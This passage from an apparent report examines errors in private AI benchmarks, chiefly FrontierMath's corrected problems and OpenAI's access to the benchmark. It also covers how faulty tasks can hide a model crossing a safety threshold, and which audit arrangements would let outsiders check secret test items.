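| May 2026 | Problems that an AI-assisted review flagged for fatal errors | About a third |
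| June 2026 | Problems corrected or removed | 42% |

The two earliest estimates come from Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), which covers only the three easier tiers. The errors it refers to are fatal ambiguities in the wording, wrong answers in the key and faults in the program that checks answers. Epoch collected errors as it found them and planned to correct them periodically. For instance, it found faults in two of the hardest problems while testing GPT-5.2 Pro. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro should have received credit for both, and that four other model scores also had to be raised.

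A systematic search found far more errors. On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that Epoch believed most of the flags were correct. Epoch promised corrected scores after a thorough human review. On June 12 it released a corrected version, with 135 of the original 350 problems corrected and 12 removed. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a later mathematics paper, also describes this version as the result of a thorough human review. Epoch corrected or removed problems at similar rates in the three easier tiers (128 of 300, or 43%) and the hardest tier (19 of 50, or 38%).

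The final count is about 30 problems higher than the AI-assisted review's. The human reviewers may have found errors that the AI missed, or the total may include corrections to faults that were not fatal. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical", which suggests that most were serious enough to affect grading.

Epoch, which built FrontierMath, found the errors itself about 19 months after the benchmark first appeared. Its estimate of the error rate at release was too low by a factor of six, and even the rate it had called conservative was only a quarter of the share of problems it later corrected or removed.

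Epoch also seems to have misjudged what models could do because of the errors. By October 2025, models had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in the three easier tiers (57%) at least once, in 127 runs. Epoch estimated that more runs would raise this to 70% at most. It allowed for errors in another 10% and concluded that the remaining 20% were probably beyond the models of the time. A researcher also gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten randomly chosen unsolved problems, and it solved none of them.

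Eight months later, Epoch left 172 of the 300 problems in those tiers unchanged, which is also 57%. The match may be a coincidence, because a model can sometimes solve a problem despite a fault in it. But if most of the faulty problems were among the 125 that no model had solved, models had already solved nearly all the sound ones, and several of the ten problems in the extra test would have been impossible however many attempts GPT-5 made. Models fail repeatedly both on very hard problems and on problems with wrong answer keys, and Epoch could not tell the two apart without rechecking the mathematics.

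Every model scored higher on the corrected version, and the best, Claude Fable 5, reached 87% on the easier tiers and 88% on the hardest. How much any single model gained is less certain. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a marketing firm's summary of other sources, puts GPT-5.5 at about 35% on the hardest tier before the correction and 72.5% after it. The corrections could hardly explain the whole gain. At 35%, GPT-5.5 would have solved 17 of the 48 private problems. If it had also solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have had 29 of the 41 private problems that remained, or 71%, still below 72.5%. Luck or a change in test settings probably contributed.

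FrontierMath suggests that private benchmark builders are not clearly better than public ones, since even careful experts with access to the whole test missed most of its errors and badly underestimated how many there were. It does not show that private benchmarks are worse. FrontierMath's problems are much harder to check than MMLU's, and Epoch looked for the errors, corrected them and published the count. MMLU went longer without a systematic audit, even though anyone could read its questions.

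It is only one case, and people know about it because Epoch chose to publish. Other builders who check their secret tests may not publish the results, either because they found few errors and have little to announce or because they found many and might prefer not to announce them.

### Who could see FrontierMath

OpenAI could see all 290 private problems in FrontierMath's easier tiers and the solutions to 237 of them, as well as 28 problems in the hardest tier with their solutions. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owns the problems it commissioned and that Epoch cannot share the questions and answers with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. In a reply on the forum page *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on this material.

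The arrangement gave access to a company whose own models took the test, while an independent mathematician who wanted to check the answers would have needed that company's consent. OpenAI may have had good commercial reasons for this, but the reasons for keeping the problems secret don't require it. A mathematician who promises not to circulate the problems is no more likely to leak them than a company is, and has less to gain from training a model on them.

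Its access to the solutions did not lead to a full correction before 2026 either. Someone allowed to read a test may not check it, so an access arrangement also has to specify who will check it.

### How errors can hide a crossed threshold

Suppose a company has promised to add safeguards if a model scores at least 80% on a private test of 200 tasks. Unknown to the company, 20 of the tasks are impossible to pass because of wrong answer keys or faulty graders. A model that solves 85% of the other 180 tasks passes 153, which is 76.5% of the whole test. The company concludes that the model is below the threshold, although the model scored above 80% on the sound tasks.

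The same errors would not change a ranking of models. A weaker model that solves 80% of the sound tasks would score 72%, so the company could still tell which model was stronger.

If a share *e* of the tasks is impossible, then to reach a threshold *t* a model must solve at least *t*/(1 − *e*) of the rest.

| Share of impossible tasks | Accuracy on sound tasks needed to score 80% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
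| 5% | 84% |
| 10% | 89% |
| 16.4% | 96% |
| 20% | 100% |
| 30% | No model can reach the threshold |

If a fifth of the tasks in a test are impossible, a model must solve all the others to reach a threshold of 80%. If more than a fifth are impossible, no model can reach the threshold, and a reader might take the plateau in scores below it as evidence that models had stopped improving.

False passes have the opposite effect. If a grader accepts any answer to 20 of the 200 tasks, a model that solves only 140 of the other 180 (78%) will reach the threshold. The company may then pay for safeguards it did not need, which is a less dangerous mistake.

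Audits of physics benchmarks indicate how large the effect can be. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-graded leading models' answers on three tests built from public sources. After they dropped flawed questions and corrected the grading, the models' average score over four attempts rose by 46 percentage points, to between 85% and 95%, so it must have been below 49% before. A company that used such a test with a threshold between 50% and 84% would typically have reached the wrong conclusion. The experts audited 152 cases in detail and blamed the model for four and the benchmark or its grader for the other 148.

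In the two of the three tests that graded answers by fixed rules, the grader caused most of the errors. In the third, most errors came from the questions or answer keys. The experts found the same problem in the physics part of HLE, whose questions come from specialists. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47% to 79% when it could use tools. These are physics tests, and nobody has shown that private tests of hazardous biology are as bad, but agreeing on an answer should be easier in physics than in most subjects.

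OpenAI gave a similar reason for auditing SWE-Bench Pro. The company uses evaluation results in decisions about releasing models, and it warned that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases.

However, fewer decisions depend on a fixed number than the example suggests. Stelling and colleagues found that all 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and that their thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. When staff weigh a score with other evidence, an error shifts their judgment by an unknown amount rather than reversing a decision. Several companies also measure risk relative to competitors, as Meta did when it compared Code World Model with models already available. Errors often cancel out in such comparisons. The premise about thresholds therefore holds best for companies that have committed to a number. Vague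 thresholds avoid the problem, but they make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a faulty test affected the outcome.

### How far other safeguards make up for errors

**A human baseline** lets a company compare the model with experts instead of a fixed number. If experts solve 80% of the sound tasks in the example, they score 72% on the whole test, because the 20 impossible tasks count against them too. The model scores 76.5%, so the company correctly concludes that the model outperforms the experts. The same applies to the Virology Capabilities Test, on which the leading model in the original study scored 43.8% and virologists averaged 22.1%. If a fifth of the answers in the key were wrong and no one ever gave those answers, the true scores would be about 55% and 28%, and the model would still be about twice as accurate as the experts.

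This works only if the errors hurt people and models equally. A wrong answer key gives credit to someone who shares the question-writer's mistaken belief and marks down a model that follows the published literature. A grader that can't read a model's output, as happened with Qwen3.6 on RedSage-Bench, won't affect people who fill in a form. The virologists also answered only questions in their own specialties, while the model answered questions from every specialty, so each virologist faced a different set of possible errors than the model did.

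**Reading the transcripts.** In the example, the model fails 47 tasks, of which 20 are impossible. An expert who read all 47 attempts should notice problems with many of the tasks, and reading 47 transcripts is not much work before a major release. This is probably the best answer to the threshold problem, because it checks the tasks where an error would hide a dangerous ability. But the reader must judge the answers independently, because someone who trusts the answer key will assume that a correct answer marked wrong is the model's mistake. Reviewing failures also can't find false passes.

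Suppose a company runs three tests, and errors give each a 30% chance of missing a model that should have crossed the test's threshold. If one crossing is enough to trigger safeguards, and the errors are independent, the company will miss the model only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). If all three tests must agree, it will miss the model about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). Adding tests can therefore make a miss less or more likely, depending on the rule. The errors may not be independent if one team wrote all the tests or the tests share a grader. Averaging the three scores helps less than one might expect, because most of the errors in these audits push scores in the same direction.

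Stelling and colleagues recommend setting thresholds with a safety margin, because dangerous abilities could arise unexpectedly. A margin can also allow for errors in the test. If 10% of the tasks are impossible, lowering the threshold from 80% to 72% restores the intended standard. But it is hard to choose the right size for the margin. A test builder who relied on Epoch's conservative assumption of 10% would have set the threshold at 72%, but with 42% of the tasks impossible, the right figure would have been about 46%. The margin also has to cover other uncertainties, such as better software that lets a model do more than it could during the test.

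All four safeguards reduce the harm that undetected errors can do, but none shows how many errors a secret test has. Setting the margin sensibly requires an estimate of that number.

### Which arrangements let outsiders read the items

Several proposals would make secret tests more trustworthy, but only some of them would let anyone outside the company look at the questions.

| Arrangement | Can outsiders read the items? | Errors it could catch | Main weakness |
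|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted outside reviewers | Yes, all or a random part | Wrong keys, unclear questions and faulty graders | The builder may control what they publish |
| A released sample | Yes, but only the sample | Any common error | Misses rare errors, and the builder may choose the best items |
| Retired items | Yes, after the builder replaces them | The same errors, but late | Unsuitable for items that stay hazardous |
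| Audit agents that the builder runs | No | Contradictory instructions, broken files and many wrong keys | Outsiders can't check the verdicts |
| Reporting standards | No, apart from any published examples | Missing baselines and unexplained thresholds | Can't reveal a wrong key |
| Evaluators who work inside the company | Only if the agreement covers them | Potentially all of them | Depends on the agreed scope |
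| Laws that require a safety framework | No | Missing or vague commitments | Don't concern individual items |

Having vetted reviewers check the test comes closest to a normal outside audit. They don't need to see all of it, because if they check 60 randomly chosen items and find no errors, the error rate is probably below 5%. The builder can divide those items among several experts so that nobody sees more than a few hazardous questions. Each expert should answer before seeing the key, since seeing it first might sway their judgment. The builder would also have to let the reviewers publish the error rate, which reveals nothing dangerous.

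A public sample can be smaller if the only aim is to detect a badly faulty test. Epoch has made 12 FrontierMath problems public, though it did not present them as a random sample. If 42% of the problems in the full test were faulty, a random sample of 12 would have contained about five faulty ones, and the chance of it containing none would have been about 1 in 700 (0.58¹²). Properly checking 12 random problems could therefore have shown that the estimate of 7% was probably too low. But a sample of 12 can't establish that a test is good, because even if all 12 problems are sound, the test's error rate could be as high as 22%.

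Publishing retired questions works well for mathematics tests, where old questions do no harm. Outsiders can use them to judge how careful the builder was, which gives some indication of the quality of the questions still in use. A builder can't safely publish a question about a dangerous laboratory procedure, because the information remains dangerous after the question is retired.

Audit agents avoid the problem of disclosure, because the builder can run them privately and publish only the results. Epoch's review of FrontierMath shows that this can work on a private test. OpenAI also argues that better models have recently made flaws much easier to find. Wang and colleagues have released their agent, which independently flagged both of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that they cite from OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark's retirement, without searching the web or looking up the original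 code changes. They ran it on a Claude model, so a builder with hazardous test items would have to either send the items to Anthropic or adapt the software to run on its own model.

A private audit can also fail without anyone noticing. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes how this happened in a study of whether altering the format of benchmark questions would change scores. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, almost every alteration changed the prompt in an older version of the software, but none changed it in the version that produced the scores, because that version built its own prompt from other data. An auditor who saw only the unchanged scores might have called the benchmark robust. The researchers corrected the fault and released a log with the date of each discovery, the results it affected and the numbers before and after.

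A builder of a secret test could publish a similar log with the questions removed. The builder could also plant a few dozen known errors in the test before the audit and report how many the agent found, which would help outsiders judge how much to trust a low error count.

STREAM, a 2025 standard for reports on chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to disclose what their tests measure, how they ran them and how the results influenced their decisions. A reader could learn from such a report that nobody outside the company had checked the answer key, or that the company had no human baseline, but still couldn't find a wrong answer. A standard would help more if it also asked for the error rate from an independent check of randomly chosen items.

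An outside evaluator who works inside a company for weeks or months could read the test items if the agreement allowed it. METR's researchers worked inside Anthropic, but they were studying how much AI had accelerated the company's research, not checking an answer key, and Anthropic redacted much of their best evidence from the published report. To check a test of hazardous biology, the evaluators would need to include biologists or be free to consult some.

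Legal duties so far concern documents more than tests. Besides California's SB-53, Stelling and colleagues describe a European rule that companies signing the EU's Code of Practice must give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. A company can meet both duties without showing any test items to outsiders. It also remains unclear what would count as a violation of the Californian law. Companies do little to make up for these limits themselves. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on involving internal auditors.
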